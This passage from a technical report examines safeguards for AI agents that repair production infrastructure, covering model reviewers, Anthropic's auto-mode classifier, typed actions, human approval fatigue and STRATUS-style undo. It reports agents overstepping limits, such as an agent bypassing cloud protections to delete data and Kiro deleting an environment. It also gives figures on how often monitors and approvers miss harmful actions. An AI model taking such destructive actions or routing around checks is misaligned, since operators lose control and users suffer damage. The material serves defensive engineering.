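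That value comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. They estimate that the ten carry about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for the effective number of judges gives the same answer:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1+9\times 0.21} \approx 3.5.$$

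As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$, or about 4.8. At that level of correlation, even a hundred judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The judges in the study compared the quality of AI systems and did not review repairs, so the correlation in operations could be higher or lower.

The rule for combining reviewers' verdicts also affects how many errors they catch. If either of two reviewers can block an action, they catch more harmful proposals but also stop more good ones. Two independent reviewers that each wrongly stop 10% of good actions will together stop 19%. If both must object to block an action, they stop fewer good actions but miss more harmful ones. Hossain and colleagues found that the best voting method depends on whether most judges share an error or only a small group does. They recommend using a small set of cases with trusted answers to choose the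 method before applying it to new cases.

Agreement between graders is weak evidence that they are accurate. Jarmak gives the extreme case of two graders that pass everything and so agree 100% of the time. A team should therefore test its reviewer on harmful proposals from its own agent. It needs to collect these deliberately, because a representative sample may contain too few. In Jarmak's example, 2% of the items have a defect, so a representative sample of 100 contains two, and missing one changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

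### Measured catch rates and false alarms

Ta and colleagues at Apple had a reviewer check GPT-4o's tool calls before they ran, and counted the errors it fixed and the correct calls it broke. Their first test used single requests from a public benchmark.

| Reviewer | Wrong calls fixed | Right calls broken | Accuracy when a suitable tool exists | Accuracy at recognising that none does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
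| None | – | – | 90.9% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o, first instructions | 30.2% | 14.2% | 89.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o, improved instructions | 34.9% | 12.9% | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| o3-mini, improved instructions | 36.8% | 11.7% | 91.8% | 91.0% |

They emphasise that o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, fixed errors at about three times the rate at which it broke correct calls. That ratio sounds better than it is. If the agent is right a share $a$ of the time, a reviewer that fixes a share $u$ of wrong calls and breaks a share $v$ of right ones raises accuracy only when

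$$(1-a)\,u > a\,v.$$

An agent that is right 90.9% of the time makes ten correct calls for every wrong one, so a reviewer raises accuracy only if it fixes errors at more than ten times the rate at which it breaks correct calls. If the reviewer fixed 36.8% of errors and broke 11.7% of correct calls, accuracy would drop to about 84%. The reported accuracy rose to 91.8%, so the two percentages must refer to a narrower set of cases than the paper's definitions suggest. The accuracy columns are the safer guide, and they show a gain of one point on one kind of task and six on the other.

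The inequality also implies that a reviewer whose behavior doesn't change becomes less useful as the agent improves. This matters less for high-stakes actions, because a missed error can do serious damage.

In a second test, with longer customer-service conversations, the success rate rose from 48.7% to 55.8% when GPT-4o reviewed calls made by the same model. All the gain came from telecoms, where success rose from 41.2% to 64.0%. Airline and retail tasks got slightly worse. The overall success rate was lower, at 52.9%, with instructions written for this benchmark than with the general ones, so a team can't assume that more detailed instructions will help.

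The average conversation took 384 seconds with review and 159 without, a difference of about six seconds per review, including any revision. These reviewers read only the conversation, and querying a live system would add time.

Sawarni and colleagues tested review in a randomized experiment. Each time an agent proposed a tool call, software either sent the call to a reviewer or ran it immediately, with equal probability. The reviewer was GPT-6 Luna, and the agents ran on two smaller models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could estimate the effect of review for each type of call.

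In a simulated shop, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls helped when it cancelled orders or changed items, but the result for payment changes was too uncertain to show whether review helped. For Haiku 5.5, review had almost no effect on read calls overall but helped when the agent looked up account details. On a simulated phone, reviewing calls about time and calculations added 1.8 points to a score out of 100 (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing calls to a tool that converts dates into timestamps added 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6).

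This supports reviewing some types of action and not others. Choosing which ones requires a second experiment, because the researchers examined 49 groups in the phone test, and two or three of the intervals would exclude zero by chance even if review did nothing. The reviewer was also much stronger than the agents and could replace their calls with its own, so some of the benefit may have come from letting a better model decide. Companies that already run their best model as the agent can't expect the same gain.

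Figures from real use are rare. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks the coding agent's tool calls before they run, looking for destructive actions such as mass file deletion. According to notes published by samsen-knowledge, the classifier has two stages, both using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first quickly allows or flags each call, and the second reasons at length about the flagged calls. The classifier sees the user's messages and the tool calls but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't persuade it to allow a call. gu-log (2026) summarizes Anthropic's results.

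| Test set | What the figures count | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from real use | Calls wrongly flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its task | Cases missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Cases missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can clear a flagged call but can't flag a new one, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. That makes sense for a coding agent that makes thousands of mostly harmless calls. For a short list of dangerous operations, the stricter first stage alone may be better. With the invented costs used earlier for deleting a volume, its extra catches would be worth about $4,200 per proposal, and its extra false alarms would cost about $200.

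The 17% is about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Of the three sets of cases, this one is the closest to the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic says in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's testing.

### Stopping an error compared with repairing it

A system could instead let actions run and repair any damage afterwards. Wang and colleagues tested how well this works in a small experiment with 32 tasks in configuration management, order processing, incident recovery and data publication. They ran each task three times, which gave 96 samples, and planted a fault in 72 of them. In a refund task, for example, the fault might be selecting the wrong order, skipping the policy check or relying on an outdated observation.

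Every change to an order left a permanent audit record, so an agent that changed the wrong order could restore it but could not erase the record of the change. The researchers therefore gave each run two scores, one for whether the final state was correct and one for whether the agent had avoided unsafe operations along the way.

The experiment compared four settings, each of which added something to the one before. In the first, the agent received no help. In the second, it could attempt a repair after failing a final test, but it wasn't told what was wrong. In the third, a detector watched the run and interrupted the agent when it was confident that something had gone wrong. In the fourth, another component also identified the earliest faulty step. All four settings started from the same recorded steps and system state and used the model deepseek-v4-flash.

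| Setting | Correct and safe | Correct final state | Safe | Average number of tool steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 8.00 |
| With repair after the run | 50.0% | 99.0% | 50.0% | 16.11 |
| With detection during the run | 85.4% | 97.9% | 87.5% | 12.48 |
| With the faulty step identified | 87.5% | 100.0% | 87.5% | 11.24 |

Repair after the run corrected the final state in all but one sample, but safety stayed at 50.0% because the unsafe operations had already run. A team that checked only the final state would have rated the system almost perfect. Detection during the run cut the number of unsafe runs from 48 to 12 because it could interrupt the agent before one error led to others. It also took three to four fewer steps per run than repair at the end.

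Identifying the faulty step fixed two more samples, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues don't claim that it improves reliability in general.

The detector identified all 72 faulty runs and raised no false alarms in the 24 clean ones, but this result is unrealistically good because the researchers planted the faults themselves. With so few clean runs, a false-alarm rate of 10% is still plausible. The 96 runs also repeat only 32 tasks, so they provide less information than 96 independent runs would.

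In the 12 runs that remained unsafe, the agent took an irreversible action before the detector's next checkpoint. Holding each order update until a reviewer had confirmed the order number could have prevented these actions, although the experiment didn't test this.

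## Permissions, fixed checks and human approval

A reviewer can stop a harmful action only if the action can't run without the reviewer's approval. An instruction such as "ask before deleting anything" doesn't guarantee that, as the PocketOS deletion showed. A reviewing model can also reach different verdicts on the same evidence. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026) regards this variability as fundamentally at odds with safety-critical work and describes a system in which ordinary code checks every plan a model writes.

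### A rollback request and eight barriers

Suppose the supervisor in the payment incident asks to roll back the release on the six affected servers, one at a time, and a reviewing model agrees. The company also requires an engineer's approval for changes to services that take payments. The request may still have to pass eight barriers before it reaches the servers, and all except the engineer's approval can be ordinary code.

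| Barrier | What happens to the request | A mistake it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and scope | The platform confirms that the repair agent sent it, with credentials that cover only the payment service | A log-reading specialist tries to change a server |
| Typed list of actions | Code confirms that "roll back release" is an allowed action and that the service, version and servers are valid | The agent sends a free-form command that also deletes files |
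| Policy rules | Code confirms that no other repair is under way and that the release didn't change the format of stored data | Two agents repair the same servers at once |
| Dry run | The deployment tool lists what would change, without changing it | The rollback would also replace a disk |
| Blast-radius limit | Code works out which services depend on these servers and how many servers can be out of use | All six servers restart together |
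| Human approval | An engineer reads the request and the evidence | The finance team is halfway through a task that no tool shows |
| Limited first rollout | One server changes while the others wait | The old version won't start with today's settings |
| Check of the result | Code compares speed, errors and memory with readings from before the change | The command succeeds but payments are still slow |

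The automatic checks are fast, so it makes sense to run them first and send the engineer only the requests that pass. The dry run can also show the engineer what the command would do, for instance that changing a virtual machine's type means replacing the machine. It can't predict how the old version will handle today's traffic, so the change goes to one server first.

Delegation makes it harder to check who a task came from. A specialist receives the supervisor's brief where a user's instructions would normally appear, so a task that no user asked for can look authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that examines the task when one agent hands it to another. Before the second agent's results go back, the classifier examines everything that agent did.

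A list of typed actions is stricter than a list of permitted commands. A typed action has a fixed name and fields that code can check, whereas permission to run Python allows any Python program. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of those rules covered a whole programming language.

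The barriers also have to cover every route to the system. The agent at PocketOS bypassed its cloud provider's protections, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents are designed to look for another path when they are denied permission. The safest arrangement gives the credentials that can change production only to the program that runs the checks, so an agent that finds another route has no credentials to use there.

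### The Azure network system

Malik, who works in Microsoft's Azure networking group, describes agents that repair routers, switches, load balancers and firewalls in a cloud network serving millions of customers. Four agents handle each incident in turn:

- The Intake Agent classifies the incident and decides whether the system is competent to handle it.
- The Planning Agent picks the likeliest cause and writes a plan with success criteria and conditions for aborting.
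- The Execution Agent locks the devices, records their state and carries out the plan, checking intermediate results.
- The Verification Agent runs health checks, watches for a relapse over a set period and undoes the change if the checks fail.

An orchestration layer passes messages between the agents and calls a person if one doesn't respond in time. The plans draw on playbooks that the system builds by recording how engineers resolve incidents, extracting the common steps and testing them against past cases.

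Each agent has its own identity and a set of devices it may access, and code sorts actions into read-only, low-risk, high-risk and destructive. Separate limits restrict how often agents may act and how many devices they may affect at once. Before a repair, code also works out which services and customers would suffer if the repair failed, whether there is enough spare equipment to cover for the device, and whether other work could make the damage worse. A switch may be safe to restart on most days but not while its backup is down for maintenance. If the possible damage exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the repair and calls a person.

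The system has five levels of autonomy, which overlap with the authority levels of Zhao and colleagues.

| Malik's level | What the agent may do | Closest level of Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0: advisory | Suggest actions for a person to carry out | 1 or 2 |
| 1: supervised | Act once a person has approved | 3 |
| 2: monitored | Act alone, with a person reviewing afterwards | 4 |
| 3: autonomous | Act alone on approved kinds of incident | 4 |
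| 4: self-improving | Refine its own procedures as well | None |

An agent moves up a level when it meets set thresholds for a minimum period on five measures: success rate, time to resolution, needless or incorrect actions, how often the system has to undo its changes, and how often people overrule it. It moves down automatically. Too many failures on one kind of incident lower its level for that kind, and a rise in failures overall can return the whole system to advice only. This is better than a single, permanent grant of autonomy, because an agent may be good at replacing failed links and poor at diagnosing routing faults. The method suits the top level less well, because once an agent rewrites a procedure, the record that earned its promotion describes the old version.

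Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of incidents with well-understood causes without human help, in minutes instead of hours. Malik also reports that fewer than 5% of cases involved an unnecessary repair, and that none of these repairs affected customers. Malik is the paper's only author and works for the company. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents, which makes the safety claim hard to judge. If there were 50 unnecessary repairs and none did visible harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 6%. With 5,000, it would be below 0.1%. The 90% figure also excludes incidents whose causes aren't well understood, and Malik doesn't say what share of all incidents those make up.

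### Seven allowed actions

*Rebooting Microreboot* describes a smaller system, but its evaluation gives counts. The system's planner can use seven kinds of action: restart a service, drain traffic from it, restore the traffic, cut off calls to an unstable dependency, limit the rate of requests, add or remove capacity, and restore an earlier configuration. A company can add other actions if it specifies how to undo each one and which resources the action locks.

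Code decides which services a repair may touch by using recent request records to work out what the failing service depends on. Suppose the payment service is failing and the planner wants to restart both it and the shopping cart. If payment doesn't depend on the cart, the code rejects the plan and reports that the cart is out of scope. The planner can then remove the cart and try again before the verifier agent reviews the plan.

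*Rebooting Microreboot* counts an agent's action as harmful if it worsens response times or errors by more than 10% for more than 30 seconds. The table shows how often that happened in simulation and on a live ten-service test application, with 95% confidence intervals for the live tests.

| What the agents could do | Simulation, 100 incidents each | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Run any command | 77% | 90% of 30 incidents (74–98%) |
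| Propose the seven actions, checked by code | 24% | 0 of 30 (0–12%) |
| The same, with the verifier agent | 4% | 0 of 50 (0–7%) |

The restricted actions and the code account for most of the improvement. The verifier removed five-sixths of the remaining harm in simulation, but in the live test there was none left for it to prevent. The evidence for adding a model reviewer therefore comes from the simulation, where the designer had calibrated the model of harm to the agents' behaviour. All the agents ran on GPT-4, and a current model with unrestricted commands might do much less damage than one would expect from the 90% figure.

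The agents took about 13 seconds to diagnose, plan and verify, while the code took a tenth of a second to run the plan. For services that receive outside traffic, recovery took 73.4 seconds with the agents and 75.1 with the platform's automatic restart. For other services, recovery time rose from about 10 seconds to 23 with the agents. The paper therefore presents the design as a safety measure and makes little claim that it is faster.

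Its main weakness is the map of dependencies. If the company records half of its requests, the map shows only 46% of the connections, and the code may approve a restart that disrupts a service missing from the map. Because the check is fixed, it will repeat that mistake every time. The design also assumes that agents make honest mistakes, and offers no defence against an attacker who plants instructions or falsifies the measurements.

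### Safer interfaces and collateral damage

*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on an emulated network shared by many customers. It kept the model, task and budget the same and changed only the interface through which the agent acted. The interfaces ranged from a raw command shell to a typed request for a whole service, which software then applied, tested and undid if it failed. Between these were a shell limited to configuration commands, with a snapshot to return to, and a version of that shell that also blocked specific destructive commands.

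The agent was far more reliable with the typed interface. When asked to add, move and remove sites for one customer, it completed all six runs with the typed interface and none of six with the raw shell. It used about 42,000 tokens per run with the typed interface and 375,000 with the shell, although the shell figure reflects the 40-step limit at which the agent failed. In a simpler task with injected faults, the agent succeeded in all four runs with the typed interface and in none of four with the shell.

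No run at any level damaged another customer's service or tried a command on the blocked list. The agents usually gave up instead of forcing a change, and the network kept each customer's routes in a separate table, so a mistake for one customer couldn't spread to another.

The pilot therefore gives no evidence that a safer interface reduces collateral damage, but it is too small to rule that out. If $n$ runs cause no damage, the true rate could still be as high as roughly $3/n$. The raw shell had 30 runs across all the tasks, so it could still do damage in as many as one run in ten. Bracciale and colleagues suggest a rate of about one in 100,000 as the standard for production, and confirming that would take about 300,000 runs without damage.

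In the Microreboot test, unrestricted agents caused harm in most incidents. The two experiments differ in model, task and definition of harm, but one likely reason for their different results is that Microreboot's services depended on each other and the network's customers didn't. If so, a typed interface should prevent most damage where services share something, such as a firewall with common rules, and isolation can prevent much of the damage elsewhere.

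A restricted interface can also make an agent less effective. In the 2025 tests by Yang and colleagues, an agent that edited a description of the desired infrastructure matched a command-line agent at creating machines. But it succeeded at 33% of updating tasks, against 67% for the command-line agent, and at 40% of monitoring tasks, against 80%. The tests covered few tasks and used old models, but the monitoring result matters because an operations agent does far more monitoring than creating.

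### The AWS outage and Kiro

In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused an outage at AWS. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes in mid-December, that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the outage lasted 13 hours. A senior employee said the engineers had let the agent act without intervention.

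Amazon publicly confirmed a disruption but attributed it to user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access. The company said the same problem could have happened with any tool or by hand, and that the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon called the report of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event took place elsewhere in Amazon.

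Amazon's reply doesn't address the claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Both accounts can be true, since an agent can make a bad choice and also have access it should never have had. Narrower access would have limited the damage in either case. Amazon later introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

A separate dispute in March concerned outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said only one involved AI, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The error reached production even though the AI's advice went through a person first, and Amazon said its systems had let it spread further than they should have. The company denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements, and told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior colleague's sign-off for AI-assisted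 changes.

### What an approver needs to see

Microsoft lets customers of its Azure SRE Agent choose a run mode. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent acts and then reports what it did. Permissions are separate and determine which resources the agent can reach. Microsoft says the agent can run any command in Azure's command line, so permissions matter much more here than in a system with seven actions.

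The approval buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. Unless the customer adds a control, the agent can send an email without approval, and nobody can recall it. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, and a new agent starts in that mode, but a new incident response plan defaults to Autonomous.

In the documentation's sample request, the agent reports that a production application is slow because of high memory use, proposes a restart and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. An engineer in the payment incident might easily approve the restart, and the memory would fill up again. The request omits when memory use began to rise, what else could explain it and whether a rollback would work better.

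Uninformative approval requests have caused damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 31 of those 105, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "Run setup.py" looks routine but can start a script that does anything. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

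A better request for the payment rollback might read:

> I request approval to roll the payment service back from release 41 to release 40 on six servers, one at a time. Each server will be out of use for about a minute, and the others can carry the load. Memory use has climbed on these six since 13:05 but not on the two still running release 40. I have not yet found what is filling the memory. Restarting the servers instead would help for about an hour. Deploying release 41 again would undo the rollback and take ten minutes. This request expires at 14:40.

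Code should use the dry run to fill in the target, the effects and the way to undo the change. If the agent writes those parts and has mistaken production for a test copy, the request will repeat the mistake and the engineer may believe it. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise recommends showing in the prompt whether the user could recover from the action, but warns that more information doesn't always make oversight easier. A request with ten pages of logs would be as unhelpful as one that showed only the command.

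Approvers also need an easy way to object. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that some products let the approver attach comments or changes to a plan, which is less work than denying it and starting again.

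### Approval by habit

Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts, and later put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. A better test is how people respond to an unsafe command.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped six of the 116 it missed, so adding a person who approves prompts out of habit behind the classifier would have helped very little.

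The company was testing its own product, and none of the testers' own systems were at risk. An engineer responsible for a live payment service would presumably read more carefully. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Other research finds more resistance from human reviewers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people worked through a simulated day of 18 agent actions. The group that relied on human approval accepted 96 of the 238 prompts (40.3%) for actions that went beyond the task. Another group first wrote four rules to govern the agent. In an early sample of 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than human approval did (95% interval 10 to 40). The quality of fixed rules depends on the people who write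 them, and these people had little practice.

Habits also form over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. The changes weren't getting smaller, and approval of human colleagues' work in the same projects fell. The reviewers might have learned that the agents' code was good, but growing workload and reflex are a better explanation, according to the paper.

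This makes a common way of granting autonomy less reliable. Microsoft advises customers to watch the Azure SRE Agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switch the kinds of action they consistently approve to Autonomous. Malik's system tracks how rarely people overrule it. But *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure, in which case the agent gains autonomy because people approved its requests without reading them. A team could test for this by adding a few harmful requests that can't run, as Anthropic did, and trusting its approval record only if the approvers catch them.

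Asking less often should help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of tired reviewers to show that sending them every action can be less safe than sending a selection. Anthropic's figures illustrate how. Suppose a short list of risky actions covers 90% of the harmful ones, and a fresh approver catches 17% of those. The approver stops

$$0.90 \times 0.17 \approx 15\%$$

of all harmful actions. Asked about every action, the same person would see all the harmful ones but, once tired, stop only 5%. Drawing up the list is difficult, since the reviewers in that study agreed only moderately on which of 125 actions were risky, with a kappa of 0.52.

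### The cost of waiting for a person

A fixed check that takes a tenth of a second costs less than a dollar at the invented outage cost of $500 a minute used earlier. Microreboot's verifier takes about three seconds and costs $26, while an engineer who takes ten minutes costs $5,000.

Whether that is worth paying depends on how carefully the engineer reads. In the earlier example of deleting a volume, with a 2% chance of losing $2 million, an approver who catches 60% of harmful deletions prevents an average loss of $24,000. One who catches 13.6% prevents

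$$0.02 \times 0.136 \times \$2{,}000{,}000 = \$5{,}440,$$

which barely covers the $5,245 cost of the delay and of wrongly stopping good actions. A deletion can usually wait until the outage is over, so the delay need not cost anything. A rollback often can't, and even in the earlier case where it could corrupt payment records, careful review was worth only $3,000, less than a ten-minute wait costs.

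Hurrying the engineer is a poor remedy. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with an AI's help. In 560 assessments, they changed their first judgement to match the AI's 67 times, and 38 of those changes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these mistaken changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

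An engineer can approve predictable repairs before anything fails. For example, when developers deploy release 41, they could authorise a return to release 40 within the next day, one server at a time, as long as the format of stored data hasn't changed. Code can check those conditions during the incident without waking anyone. People may also think more carefully about a decision made in advance than about a prompt in the middle of a task. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although some of those rejections were probably requests for a different approach rather than safety objections.

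## Undoing a change that made things worse

A repair can pass every check, get an engineer's approval and still make an incident worse. For example, the old version of the payment service might not start with today's settings. The agent then needs a way to undo the repair. If it has a dependable one, it can also try repairs it isn't sure of. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on this idea. That system was also the baseline in the AOI tests.

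### Four agents, two of which may write

STRATUS repairs applications on Kubernetes, a platform that runs programs in small units called pods. A detection agent notices a failure and records how bad it is. A diagnosis agent traces failing requests from service to service to find a starting point, then looks for the cause. These two agents have read-only access. A mitigation agent plans a repair and carries it out, and an undo agent reverses the repair if it fails. Both of these agents can change the system, so the state machine prevents them from ever running at the same time.

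Each time the mitigation agent changes something, STRATUS adds the command to a stack, along with the earlier state of whatever the command altered. The undo agent restores these states from newest to oldest. The order matters if the mitigation agent patched the same service twice, because restoring the states in the opposite order would leave the first patch in place.

Kubernetes makes undoing a change fairly simple. An operator declares what the system should look like, and the platform works to match that description, so the undo agent only has to resubmit the old description. The agent makes no judgements, but Chen and colleagues keep it separate so that they can later give it choices, such as undoing only some of the changes.

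STRATUS refuses commands that it can't undo. It won't delete a namespace, which can hold a whole application, and it moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them. It also blocks commands that open an interactive session. Without its limits on commands, 10.5% of the commands from the GPT-4o version would have left the system hanging.

### The no-regression rule

To decide whether a repair has made things worse, STRATUS needs a measure of how bad things are. The severity of a state $s$ is

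$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of alerts, $|V|$ the number of violated service-level agreements (promises about speed or availability) and $|L|$ the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive and reflect how much each kind of trouble matters. With weights of 1, 3 and 2, for instance, four alerts, two violated agreements and one lost machine give $4 + 6 + 2 = 12$. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite.

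The mitigation agent works in transactions, which are sequences of commands that STRATUS either keeps or undoes as a whole. The design rests on three assumptions:

- **One writer.** Only one agent can change the system at a time.
- **Exact undo.** The undo agent restores the recorded state exactly.
- **Bounded length.** A transaction contains at most $K = 20$ commands. In tests, allowing more than about 15 steps brought little further benefit.

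Each transaction then has three stages. The mitigation agent records the current state, $s_{\text{pre}}$. It runs its commands in order, which leads to a new state, $s_{\text{post}}$. Finally, it commits the transaction, meaning that it keeps the changes, if the system hasn't crashed and

$$\mu(s_{\text{post}}) \le \mu(s_{\text{pre}}).$$

Otherwise it aborts, and the undo agent restores $s_{\text{pre}}$.

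Chen and colleagues prove that, between transactions, severity never exceeds its value when the failure was detected. Call that value $b$. Severity is $b$ at the start, so the claim holds there. Now suppose it holds at some later point between transactions. Only three things can happen next:

1. An agent reads something. That changes nothing, so severity is still at most $b$.
2. A transaction commits. Its final severity is no higher than its initial severity, which was at most $b$.
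3. A transaction aborts. Exact undo brings back the earlier state, whose severity was at most $b$.

Each possible step preserves the limit, so it holds after any number of steps. The proof assumes a single writer because otherwise another agent could make a change between the measurement and the commit. The proof doesn't rely on the 20-command cap, which just keeps transactions short.

The paper illustrates the rule with invented severities. An image, in the last row, is the package from which Kubernetes starts a program.

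| Repair | Before | During | At the end | Result | What other agents see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain a machine and move its work elsewhere | 12 | 18 | 9 | Commit | 12, then 9 |
| Stop a service, patch it and start it again | 15 | 22 | 11 | Commit | 15, then 11 |
| The same, with a bad image | 15 | 24 | 30 | Undo | 15, then 15 |

Draining a machine reduces capacity before it helps, so severity rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9. A rule that allowed no rise would forbid this repair, so STRATUS compares only the severity at the start and the end.

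### Gaps in the guarantee

Users experience the severity of 30 even though the other agents never see it. Suppose the bad image keeps severity at 24 for two minutes and at 30 for six, including the time to undo it. Multiplying severity by time gives $24 \times 2 + 30 \times 6 = 228$. If the agent had done nothing for those eight minutes, the total would have been $15 \times 8 = 120$. The limit on commands doesn't limit how long they take or how high severity climbs. A ceiling on severity during a transaction would stop extreme cases, but it would hardly separate the two upgrades in the table, which have severities of 22 and 24 halfway through. Tests of agents could at least record this kind of harm. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for long-running operations agents, records measurements of the service users receive and includes the effect of severe safety violations in the score.

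The rule keeps severity from rising, but it also commits repairs that leave severity unchanged, so an agent could commit one useless change after another. Because severity is a whole number, a stricter rule that required every commit to lower it would allow at most $b$ commits before it reached zero. But that rule would also undo the first half of a repair that shows no benefit until the second half is in place.

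A live system keeps changing while agents read, although the proof assumes it doesn't. In the payment incident, memory keeps filling and retries keep growing during the diagnosis, so severity could pass $b$ before any agent has changed anything. Undo can restore the old settings but not the earlier traffic or queue lengths. In practice, then, the rule can only help prevent the agent's own changes from making the incident worse.

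The severity measure can also miss harm altogether. For example, a patch could make the payment service charge every customer twice. Calls are fast, no alert sounds and every machine is healthy, so the patch commits. Undoing it later will stop further double charges, but it won't return the money already taken. Undoing a change can't recall leaked data either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some operations need more than restoring an earlier state.

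The result also depends on when the agent measures. If it restarts the payment servers and checks five minutes later, the alerts have cleared and the restart commits, but an hour later the memory is full again.

Checking several measures helps with some of this. STRATUS checks that the alert has cleared, that test requests succeed and that the pods are healthy before it stops work. In one test, a service was running the wrong program. All its pods looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed, so STRATUS kept looking and found the fault.

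### A failed attempt and a successful one

A recorded run shows how undoing a change helps the next attempt. A hotel-booking application had lost its storage classes, the settings Kubernetes uses to create disks. Its six databases couldn't start, and all 117 test requests failed.

The mitigation agent found that one database lacked its storage class, so it created one. But the new class specified Amazon's cloud disks, and the test cluster used local ones. The final checks failed, and the undo agent deleted the class. This was essential because Kubernetes doesn't allow changes to the disk provider of an existing storage class, so the faulty class would have blocked the correct one. On its second attempt, the mitigation agent created all six classes with local disks, and after a five-minute wait every test request succeeded.

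Under the formal rule in the proof, STRATUS would probably have kept the failed attempt, since errors hadn't risen. In this run, STRATUS undid the attempt after it failed its final checks. This is stricter than the formal rule and more useful for trying again.

The five-minute wait before checking also mattered. Several pods were still failing right after the second attempt, so an immediate check could have triggered a rollback of a correct repair. But a longer wait also leaves a bad repair in place longer.

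Undo restored the cluster but did not correct the agent's diagnosis. Between attempts, STRATUS writes a note on what went wrong. This note repeated a mistaken theory that the application couldn't reach Consul, the directory its services use to find each other, and the second attempt began by restarting Consul unnecessarily. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the same distinction between an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, and the agent's changes to the world, which may be irreversible. Erasing the note would have removed the false theory, but also the useful finding about the missing storage class.

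### Results on two benchmarks

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on the 13 mitigation tasks in AIOpsLab and on 18 in ITBench, another collection of faults in live test systems. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The "reference agent" is the agent supplied with each benchmark, and Flash is a Microsoft agent for recurring incidents.

| Model | System | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|---|
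| GPT-4o | STRATUS | 69.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | Reference agent | 46.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | Flash | 38.5 | – |
| GPT-4o | ReAct | 23.1 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | STRATUS | 23.1 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Reference agent | 7.7 | – |
| Llama 3.3 | STRATUS | 23.1 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | Reference agent | 15.4 | 5.7 |

STRATUS did best with every model. On AIOpsLab with GPT-4o, it beat the next best agent by three tasks out of 13. But it took 13.5 minutes and cost $0.88 per task, compared with under four minutes and $0.21 for the reference agent. The reference agent's ITBench figures come from the ITBench paper, not a new run.

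Chen and colleagues also removed undo, and then retries, from the GPT-4o version.

| Version | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 9 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 2 of 18 |

With a single attempt, STRATUS solved fewer AIOpsLab tasks than any of the other three agents on the same model, so its advantage came from retrying. On AIOpsLab, retrying barely helped unless STRATUS first undid the failed attempt.

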